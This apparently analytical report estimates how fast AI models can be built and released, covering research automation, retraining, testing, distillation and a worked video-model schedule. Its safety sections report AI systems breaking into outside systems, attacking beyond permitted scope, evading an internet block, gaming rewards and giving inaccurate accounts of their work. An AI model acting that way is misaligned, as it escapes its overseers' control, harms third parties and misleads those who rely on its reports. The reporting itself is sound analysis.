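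Anthropic had a similar experience. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, which Anthropic called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. At both companies, the next limit after coding was people's attention. This is consistent with Ethan He's prediction, because much experimental code needs less review than product code, and a researcher may run a quick test and throw the code away. But the mistakes Ethan He worries about are the ones a hurried reviewer would miss.

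AI may be less help with those mistakes than with new code. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperformed people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. OpenAI's staff, however, say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Perhaps the agents are good at fixing faults that produce an error message and worse at finding out why a model performs slightly worse than expected.

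OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every researcher workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company also had far more computing power by then, and it doesn't say how much of the increase came from AI use and how much from computing power.

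People still did much of the work. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

A week of GPU use at OpenAI gives some support to the idea that researchers already have experiments waiting for GPUs. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The researchers therefore had other uses for the GPUs ready or could prepare them within days. This doesn't show that the replacement experiments were valuable, since a company has reason to use GPUs it has already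 paid for.

Coding agents also need GPUs. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 percent. If the share keeps growing, the agents that help researchers prepare experiments will use a noticeable part of the compute that could run those experiments.

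### Whether faster research makes research still faster

If better models speed up research, they should help developers build the next models sooner, and those models should speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

They measured models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their estimate, raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more effective compute, which can come from better algorithms instead of more chips. They also assumed that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. A model one point better must then raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to keep the acceleration going.

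They compared this with the gain so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

That is 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

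However, the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, it would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result roughly describes the recent past, and both numbers in the comparison could easily change.

Measures of output overstate how much research has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean they ran eight times as many experiments, and even if they had, the number of improvements wouldn't necessarily have grown as much.

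### Whether researchers can replace computing

The effect of AI on research speed depends largely on what extra researchers, human or artificial, can achieve with the same GPUs. If every idea takes a fixed amount of computing to test, they can achieve nothing once the cluster is full. But good researchers may need less computing. They can rule out bad ideas by reasoning, find bugs before a run, stop hopeless runs early and use a small experiment to answer the same question as a large one.

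Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. A common formula, with labour L and experimental compute E both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight, is:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much output would grow if a lab added researchers but no GPUs:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
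|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Infinite (perfect substitution) | 5.5 | 500 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, a lab could never more than double its output by adding researchers, but if it is 1, there would be no ceiling. Nobody has measured this elasticity well, so a millionfold increase in AI researchers could have a very small effect or an enormous one.

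Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may have to grow along with the final model. If a convincing test always needs 1 percent of the compute of the final run, then a final run four times as large means each test needs four times as much compute, and the same cluster can run only a quarter as many.

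Better evidence would require the companies' cooperation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. Using AI agents as the additional labour would make the experiment cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though their answers would be guesses.

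Some evidence suggests that AI can help choose experiments as well as run them. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with those of its models, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the staff 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. If models get much better at this, labs could learn more from the same GPUs, though they would still have to run each experiment to find out whether it was the right choice.

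### Whether retraining holds everything up

Even if experiments became very fast, training each new model would still take time. This matters in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do AI research and progress keeps accelerating through better software alone. If every generation needs three months of training, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly the systems find new ideas.

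*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (Forethought, 2025), a research note that Forethought calls rough, examines this objection. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers it together with the cost of experiments and concludes that both problems have possible workarounds.

One way around the delay is to use better algorithms to shorten the runs. Suppose that each generation makes training four times as efficient. The developer could use half of that gain on a logarithmic scale to give the next model twice as much effective compute, and the other half to train it in half the time:

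90 + 45 + 22.5 + 11.25 + … = 180 days

The runs would never take more than 180 days in total, however many generations there were. Retraining would slow the process down without stopping it from accelerating. Forethought similarly argues that a lack of data for entirely new methods makes each step take longer, but that each step can still be faster than the one before.

Runs can't keep getting shorter forever, because the updates in a training run have to happen one after another. If a run needed at least 10 days, as in the earlier estimate for 10 trillion tokens, the fifth run would take 10 days instead of about 5.6. Later runs would be no shorter unless the developer found a way to train with fewer or faster updates. The developer could also improve an existing model instead of starting again, which avoids most of the delay but may not be possible when the new method requires a different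 design.

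## From a trained model to a released one

When training ends, the developer has a set of weights that the public can't use yet. It still has to test the model, fix the faults it finds, make the model cheap enough to run, find GPUs to run it on and decide who gets access first. The developer can do some of this work during training, but the rest has to wait for the final weights and so adds to the minimum build time.

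| Step | Possible during training | Has to wait for the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and safety tests | Write the tests and run them on checkpoints | Run them again on the finished model |
| Outside testing | Agree on access, build test environments, test checkpoints | Confirm the findings |
| Fixes | Repair faults found in checkpoints | Repair faults that appear late, then retest |
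| Making the model cheap to run | Practise on a checkpoint | Make and test the final cheap version |
| Serving capacity | Reserve GPUs and write the software | Measure the real speed |
| Staged access | Choose the first customers | Let them in |

### Testing before training ends

Developers already test models during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning, which helps the company decide whether to continue or change a run. According to OpenAI's safety overview, a model like GPT-6 Astra, the company's September 2026 flagship, must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

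The gap between the end of training and release can therefore be short. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced at the start of September that Astra's training was complete. The first customers got access on September 3. But OpenAI had judged on August 7 that the model might have dangerous hacking skills, so much of the testing probably overlapped with training. Altman may also have delayed his announcement, so the true gap could be longer than two days.

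Testing a checkpoint is risky because later training can change the model's behaviour. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported complaints that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. A developer can check whether two versions behave alike by repeating a sample of the tests on the final weights, which takes much less time than repeating all of them.

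### How much time outside testers get

METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It called this a relatively short time and said it had tested the model only with simple supporting software. The Financial Times reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newer models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

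Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different kinds of test. A fixed set of questions runs faster on more GPUs. Finding a fault that nobody thought to test for takes a series of experiments, and people have to read the results of each one before choosing the next.

Outside testers can also reach different results from the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation before Astra's release. Astra carried out attacks outside its permitted scope in 29.2 percent of attempts, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release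 after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. Still, a developer that relied only on OpenAI's test would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Preparing for outside tests also takes time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists new rules that Anthropic asked its testing partners to follow after Claude models broke into real computer systems during badly configured tests. Before a hacking test, partners should confirm that the task is solvable and check the test environment for weaknesses. They should then have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision. Partners can build the environment during training, but the escape attempt has to wait until they have the model.

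A much longer form of outside testing began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its systems from the inside. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. That is longer than xAI's whole schedule for Grok Imagine. But Apollo will study training data and checkpoints as well as finished models, so OpenAI doesn't have to delay a release until the team finishes. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but complains that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

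Testers can miss serious faults even when they have more time. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the hacking incidents.

### Step distillation

Video models need another stage of work before release because the version that comes out of training is slow. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a clear video remains, and each step requires running the whole model. Ethan He told Latent Space that a typical model needs about 100 steps, and some need about 1,000.

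Running the model with 8 big steps instead of 100 small ones usually gives a poor video. The starting noise could turn into many different videos, and a single big step tends to produce a blurred average of them.

In step distillation, a second model, the student, learns to take the big steps. The original model, the teacher, turns some noise into a video in 100 steps. The student starts from the same noise but may use only 4 or 8 steps, and the training program adjusts its weights to bring its video closer to the teacher's. After many examples, the student can handle new noise and new descriptions without the teacher.

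His intuition is that this works because the student only has to imitate the teacher, a model of fixed size whose output is much simpler than the enormous variety of internet videos the teacher had to learn from.

Developers often combine this with other methods. In a consistency model, the student learns to produce the same final video from any point along the teacher's path from noise to video, so it can skip most of the path. Another method trains a second network to distinguish generated videos from real ones, and trains the student to make videos that this network classifies as real. This is easier than reproducing a particular video, but the student may learn to make a narrower range of videos.

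NVIDIA, as He recalls, made versions of Cosmos that run in four and eight steps. A related model that turns one kind of image into another needs only one step.

The number of steps has a large effect on how many GPUs the developer needs. Suppose users request 10 million videos a day. Each step takes 2 seconds on one GPU, and the other work, such as converting the compressed result back into pictures, takes 4 seconds per video. At $2.25 per GPU-hour:

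| Steps | GPU time per video | GPUs needed | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 204 seconds | 23,600 | 12.8 cents |
| 8 | 20 seconds | 2,300 | 1.3 cents |
| 4 | 12 seconds | 1,400 | 0.8 cents |

These figures are invented and assume steady demand; a real service would need more GPUs for busy hours. Going from 100 steps to 4 cuts the cost of the service by a factor of 17 rather than 25, because the last 4 seconds don't depend on the number of steps.

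In this example, the 8-step student saves the developer about 21,000 GPUs. By Epoch AI's estimates, buying that many takes around half a year, so a team with a three-month deadline might not be able to release the model widely without distillation. Distillation would also cut the wait for a video from nearly three and a half minutes to about 20 seconds.

The final distillation can't start until the teacher is finished, so it is usually on the critical path. A team can save time by working out the method on an earlier checkpoint, then repeating it on the finished teacher. But safety and quality tests on the teacher don't fully cover the student, which has different weights and is the model people will use.

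A developer can cut the cost of each answer from a language model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision. This can change the answers slightly, so the developer has to test the modified model as well.

### Serving capacity and staged access

A video service also needs GPUs to run models other than the video model. Cosmos was trained on very detailed descriptions, so it follows short requests too literally. Someone who asks for a cat may get a motionless cat on a white background. NVIDIA therefore used a language model to expand each request into a full description, and He says this model was bigger than the 7-billion-parameter video model. It added to the running cost, but NVIDIA could use an existing open model and avoid a long training run.

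Live video needs far more capacity because each viewer may occupy a GPU the whole time they watch. He estimates that using an H100 for eight hours a day at $1 an hour would cost $240 a month per user. A service with 100,000 people watching at once would need 100,000 GPUs if each could serve only one viewer.

A developer may release a model gradually because it doesn't have enough GPUs for everyone or because it wants to limit access for safety reasons, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Semafor reported that businesses got access first so that they could fix security weaknesses. The design firm ZURB reported that many subscribers were left waiting and that Altman apologised for a "messy rollout",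 but it doesn't say whether a shortage of GPUs was to blame.

OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, in the same way. A few vetted customers got it on November 5, and the company said the other approved customers would get access over the coming weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

An estimate of the minimum build time should specify what counts as release, because the first ten customers might have access weeks before the public does. Early access is also a test, because OpenAI uses what it observes in real use to find behaviour that its fixed tests miss.

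### What happened when tests found problems

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded its monitoring. The pause included part of the training of Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back a large reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

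The two-week pause interrupted Astra's own training and may have delayed its release by up to two weeks. Holding back the large run probably did not delay the release, because that run was for future versions.

OpenAI also spent part of August strengthening the safeguards on Astra itself, and says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to do so. In a test where people disguised harmful hacking requests to get past the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first customers got Astra on September 3, 27 days after the warning on August 7, but some of that time would have gone on testing and preparation anyway.

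OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on September 28 that it would not, over safety concerns. The model worked beyond what users had authorised and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that the same persistence can lead a model to ignore its limits. Making the model more careful may also make it give up more often, so the developer has to test for both problems.

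OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That was 17 to 47 days after the original date, depending on which day in October the company had planned. OpenAI still had a new model to sell in the meantime, because the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came out on September 29, the day after the cancellation.

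In a separate incident on September 20, a research model in training got around a block on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. They found several. The company could not have known on the first day how many there would be, and it had to close them before it resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

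Anthropic has had similar delays. In February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by adding many disclaimers to look honest. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the software behind them, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks.

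| Case in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of a run | 3 days of training |
| OpenAI pauses after the September incident | 11 days |
| OpenAI pauses after the Hugging Face break-in | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 | 17 to 47 days after the planned date |
| Anthropic pauses riskier environments | several weeks |
| Anthropic freezes changes to environments | about a month |

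The replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case with a measured release delay, although it involves a different model from the one planned. The other cases delayed training or preparation, and some of that work may have had slack in its schedule. Anthropic's April freeze, for example, stopped changes to the environments but not training.

The length of a delay depends largely on where the fault comes from. If a filter outside the model can block the bad behaviour, the fix may take only days. GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown weaknesses in power-plant software during an outside company's laboratory test, and OpenAI adjusted the model's safeguards afterwards, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). If the model learned the behaviour in training, the developer may have to repair the training environments and repeat part of the run. In an Anthropic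 test, a model deliberately trained on 80 environments that allowed cheating became willing, in simulations, to attack other systems to get a high score.

Confirming a fix also takes time. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

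OpenAI now wants some of these checks to happen earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The company accepts that its new process slows releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

### What the law requires before release

Most current laws require developers to produce documents and run tests rather than observe a waiting period, and none of the three described here requires a regulator's approval before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP no later than its release. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and test for serious risks once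 a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will.

A video model trained with as much compute as Meta's Movie Gen, 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below both thresholds. The EU still expects technical documentation and a summary of the training data for such a model. A team can prepare both during training, so they needn't delay the release unless the team leaves them until the end.

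China is an exception. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public there may first have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This process can take months, and adding GPUs or engineers doesn't shorten it. The developer can still release the model elsewhere in the meantime.

Some countries also require watermarks on AI-generated video, and He says Grok Imagine had them in those countries. The software that adds a watermark doesn't depend on the final weights, so the team can write it early.

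In the United States, OpenAI and other companies have agreed to outside assessments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents in which the state says the company lost control of its AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court order could impose a waiting time before release, though the suit alone does not.

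### Putting a safety finding into the estimate

The minimum build time includes time to run the tests but not to fix any problems they reveal, so a forecast must add time for fixes. The developer can't simply add an average delay, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the tests will reveal a serious problem at all, and a fixed model may fail again.

Suppose a full round of tests takes 10 days. Each time, there is a 40 percent chance of a fault that blocks release. Fixing it takes 7 days, followed by another 10 days of testing:

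| Fixes needed | Day the model is ready | Chance of being ready by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60% |
| 1 | 27 | 84% |
| 2 | 44 | 94% |
| 3 | 61 | 97% |

The model takes at least 10 days to be ready and about 21 on average, but it can't be ready on day 21 itself. A team that needs to be at least 90 percent sure of its date should allow 44 days. It should also plan for the possibility that no fix works and it has to abandon the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

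The 40 percent figure is invented, and the 2026 cases aren't enough to estimate a better one. They come from two companies in an unusual year, and a list of delays leaves out the models that passed without trouble. The chance of failure may also change from round to round. It can rise if a fix creates new faults, or fall as fewer tests remain to be passed.

If the team spends money on faster final tests and halves the testing time to 5 days, the minimum falls to 5 days, and the model has a 94 percent chance of being ready by day 29. If it instead spends the money on earlier tests that catch half of the blocking faults during training, the chance of failing a final test falls to 20 percent. The minimum is still 10 days, but the chance of being ready by day 27 rises to 96 percent.

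## A worked estimate, compared with real projects

Suppose a team wants to train a 20-billion-parameter video model on 30 trillion tokens. LTX, the open model Ethan He mentioned, has about that many parameters, and he recalled that the training set for Cosmos had tens of trillions of tokens. The team has 10,000 GPUs from the first day, as many as NVIDIA used for Cosmos. The team downloads the videos while people write the first descriptions.

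| Step | Days | Ends on day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People describe some of the videos | 14 | 14 | Assumed |
| A captioning model describes the rest | 4 | 18 | NVIDIA's captioning speed; assumed number and length of captions |
| Train the image model | 7 | 25 | NVIDIA's tokens per image; assumed number of images |
| Train the video model | 24 | 49 | Size, data and cluster based on LTX and Cosmos; assumed utilisation |
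| Three rounds of human ratings | 21 | 70 | Assumed |
| Distil the model into a faster one | 5 | 75 | Assumed |
| Evaluate and release it | 7 | 82 | Assumed |

The seven steps must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before, so the minimum build time is the total of their durations, 82 days. The 47 days for the first step and the last three are purely assumed. The other 35 days are calculated from both published and assumed figures.

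The schedule includes no time for training a compressor, because the team can reuse an existing one. It also assumes the training software already works and leaves little room for experiments. One 8-day iteration fits into the two weeks before the descriptions arrive, when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Each further iteration that has to finish before the big runs start would add 8 days.

### The first 18 days

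The 14 days for human descriptions consist of 5 days to write the instructions and train the writers, then 9 days of writing. If 200 people work 6 hours a day and each description takes 20 minutes, they produce 3,600 a day, or 32,400 in 9 days. This is a fast schedule compared with the meeting-summary project described earlier, which allowed a week for training and three weeks for the work.

A team that finds a good enough captioning model could skip this step, but sound makes that harder. Grok Imagine 0.9 generates sound and pictures together, and He told Latent Space that most models that can describe a video don't understand audio. Language models are also poor at describing the beat and tone of music, so captioning sound takes a lot of human work. The descriptions should be detailed enough for a deaf person to reconstruct how the music sounds. The model also has to learn which sound belongs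 to which moment, but ordinary descriptions rarely cover what happens in each second.

The team has more than enough time to download the video. It wants half a billion five-second clips, or about 700,000 hours. If 30 percent of the video passes the filters, the team has to download 2.3 million hours, which takes about 5 days at 100 gigabits per second. The GPUs can cut and filter the videos in the remaining 9 days.

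The captioning model must then caption a billion images and half a billion clips. At the speed of the first Cosmos captioner, 10,000 GPUs can generate about 1.7 billion captions a day. But those captions averaged 97 words, and this team wants about 400. If captioning time is proportional to length, the job takes about 3.7 days.

### Why video training takes 24 days

The usual rule for training compute and the run-time formula give about 12 days:

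6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

3.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁸) = 1.03 million seconds, or 11.9 days

However, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* says the rule is inaccurate for NVIDIA's video models because it leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token in the clip with the others.

The size of the layers in Cosmos gives an idea of how much attention adds. Let s be the number of tokens in a clip and d the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For each token, one layer does about 28d² operations that the rule counts and 4sd operations for attention:

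extra work = 4sd ÷ 28d² = s ÷ 7d

(NVIDIA's published list of operations seems to count only half the work in one part of each layer, so the 28 here comes from the layer sizes.)

NVIDIA trained Cosmos in stages, starting with short clips at low resolution. For the version with 14 billion parameters, which has a width of 5,120, the formula gives:

| Stage | Frames per clip | Tokens per clip | Extra work for attention |
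|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 57 | 10,240 | 29% |
| High resolution | 121 | 56,320 | 157% |

If each stage supplies half of the 30 trillion tokens, attention adds 93 percent on average, which nearly doubles the 11.9 days. A model with 20 billion parameters would probably be wider than the Cosmos model, which would reduce attention's share of the compute. Using more of the tokens for long clips would raise it. Twenty-four days is therefore a round figure that could easily be off by several days.

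The team's half a billion clips are enough data for this. The model would see each clip about three times in the first stage, then see about half of the clips once at high resolution.

### Why the image model comes first

He told Latent Space that a video generator learns what words mean only from its training captions. Ten million videos might not provide enough language for the model to follow users' prompts. Training it on a billion captions costs much less with images than with videos.

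Based on the Cosmos figures, training on a billion 121-frame clips takes about 37 times as much computing as training on a billion images. An image at the higher resolution takes 3,520 tokens, and a clip takes 16 times as many. Attention adds about 10 percent to the computing for an image and 157 percent for a clip.

For the model with 20 billion parameters, one pass through a billion images would take about a day and a half on 10,000 GPUs at the same utilisation. The seven days in the schedule therefore allow between four and five passes. The image run also tests the captions and the training software, and a mistake found at that stage wastes at most a week.

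A separate image model isn't strictly necessary, though. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA alternated batches of images and video, and that training on both together made the videos better and the training faster. He used Cosmos as his source of examples but described building the image model first as standard practice, which doesn't fully match the paper. Alternating wouldn't automatically save the seven days, because the same GPUs would still have to process the images. It would save time only if the model then needed fewer images or less video.

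### What would bring the date forward

| Change to the plan | Finishing day |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Twice the GPUs for captioning and both training runs | 64.5 |
| Descriptions and ratings arrive in half the time | 64.5 |
| Both | 47 |
| Both training runs reach half the expected utilisation | 113 |
| Only 4 percent of the video passes the filters | 104 |
| The video run fails at the end and starts again | 106 |
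| The video run fails, with twice the GPUs | 76.5 |
| The video run fails, with faster human data | 88.5 |

GPUs and human data are equally important in this plan because each accounts for 35 days. Doubling the GPUs saves (4 + 7 + 24) ÷ 2 = 17.5 days, and halving the turnaround time for human data saves (14 + 21) ÷ 2 = 17.5 days.

Both figures are somewhat optimistic. The first depends on 20,000 GPUs reaching the same utilisation as 10,000, and the second depends on the team spending all seven days of each rating round waiting for people. If two days of each round go to training and testing, faster human data saves 14.5 days instead.

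Buying more GPUs is better if a training run is likely to fail, because they also make it quicker to repeat the run. Getting human data faster is more useful if the first descriptions are likely to be wrong and the team may have to order them again.

Doubling the GPUs may not cost more. Ten thousand GPUs for 35 days and 20,000 for 17.5 days both come to 8.4 million GPU-hours, or about $19 million at $2.25 per GPU-hour. The difficulty is finding a cloud company with 20,000 GPUs free for two and a half weeks. Getting human data faster usually costs more, since the team has to pay for people who are ready to start.

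The download delays the project only if the filters are strict. If 4 percent of the video passes, as in the second Cosmos pipeline, the team must download 17 million hours of video, which takes 36 days instead of 5. Captioning would then start 22 days late if it had to wait for the full download. In practice, the team would caption each clip as it arrived and lose less time.

### Grok Imagine and Cosmos

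He told Latent Space that he joined xAI in mid-2025, around the time it was about to start on video. xAI had no video infrastructure, data or model, and a few engineers built Grok Imagine 0.9 in three months. They had xAI's GPUs and general software, as well as He's experience with Cosmos. The 82-day plan assumes similar advantages.

Three months is close to 82 days, but this is only weak evidence that the method works. xAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, the amount of data or the number of GPUs. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article on the later Grok Imagine 1.0, notes that xAI disclosed nothing about how it built that version either. A model with 5 billion parameters would need about a quarter of the arithmetic that the usual rule counts, which would leave more of the three months for everything else. Anyone who picks durations after hearing that a project took three months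 is also likely to get a total near 90 days.

Cosmos is a better test because NVIDIA published much more about it. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* reports that the company trained all the models on 10,000 H100s over three months. These were four base models, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and a version of each that continues a video from its opening frames. Replacing the plan's 31 days of training with three months raises the estimate from 82 days to 141, which is still less than half of the year the project took.

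Most of that year therefore went on work that the plan leaves out. If the three months of training didn't overlap with other stages, the project would have taken nine months even with instant training. NVIDIA had to develop its own compressors and a test set for comparing them. It built another test set for programs that find cuts, and trained classifiers to recognise shaky camera movement, overlaid text and unwanted kinds of video. It also tried two types of video generator, one that removes noise from a whole clip and one that predicts the video piece by piece.

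Later teams can skip some of this work because NVIDIA released its models and compressors for others to use, and they can learn from its results without repeating the comparisons. Two projects are too few to determine how much of the difference between a year and three months comes from reusing NVIDIA's work, how much from He's experience and how much from xAI's resources.

### What held up GPT-4.5

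OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. In April 2025, three of the people who built it discussed the project with Sam Altman. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary with quotations, reports that the project began about two years before the discussion, when the company knew that a big new cluster was coming, and that preparation took about a year before the training run started. That leaves roughly ten months for training, post-training, testing and release.

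Much of the preparation consisted of experiments. The team did several very large trial runs and checked whether each improvement still helped as the models grew. Researchers and systems engineers started designing the model together six to nine months before the run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power, so the company had to make training work across several.

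The team started the run with known problems because fixing all of them first would have delayed it too much. Failures were frequent at the beginning, partly because the hardware was new. At one point the team's status tracker showed two years until completion. After the engineers fixed a few of the problems, training became much faster and the expected completion date moved closer.

One of the faults was a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, the public software that many developers use for training. When the engineers voted on what was causing their problems, this explanation got the fewest votes. According to Deciphr AI, fixing the bug also solved several other problems that had seemed unrelated. This supports He's view that small bugs matter a lot, although he was talking about model quality and OpenAI's engineers were mainly trying to keep the run going.

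The worked estimate's assumption of 35 percent utilisation is therefore risky for a cluster that nobody has used before. At half that utilisation, the plan takes 113 days. More GPUs might not have helped OpenAI much in the early months either, since each extra machine could also fail.

The discussion suggests that experience also saves a lot of time in training language models. GPT-4.5 needed hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, but the team said that retraining a model like GPT-4 had become much more manageable. Lockwood quotes them as saying that, by then, data limited some parts of the work more than computing did.

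### Other binding limits

Grok 4.8 was delayed after its main training run. On November 10, 2026, it had finished pre-training but was still in reinforcement learning, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk said that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions. xAI had also replaced much of the software for reinforcement learning and running the model with new C and C++ code.

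Neither job needs many GPUs. Rewriting the software may make later models faster to train, but it probably added to the wait for Grok 4.8. A team with a three-month deadline would usually put off the rewrite until after the release.

The projects described earlier had other limits. Physical Intelligence had to wait for robot recordings, and Meta's chat team had to wait for ratings and user tests. Olmo 3's developers spent most of their GPU time on experiments. The published figures for K2-Horizon, a family of open models from 2026, cover rollbacks and post-training but don't show how long the whole project took.

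The largest item in the 82-day plan is a single training run, which takes 29 percent of the time. In most of the real projects, the longest wait was instead for data, experiments, repairs or people.

### Announced dates and actual releases

Elon Musk often announces when xAI's next model will come out, so it is possible to compare some of his dates with what happened.

| Model | When Musk said it would come out | What happened |
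|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | Released on February 17, 2025 |
| Grok 5 | End of 2025, then the first quarter of 2026 | Not released by November 10, 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Released on August 12, 2026 |

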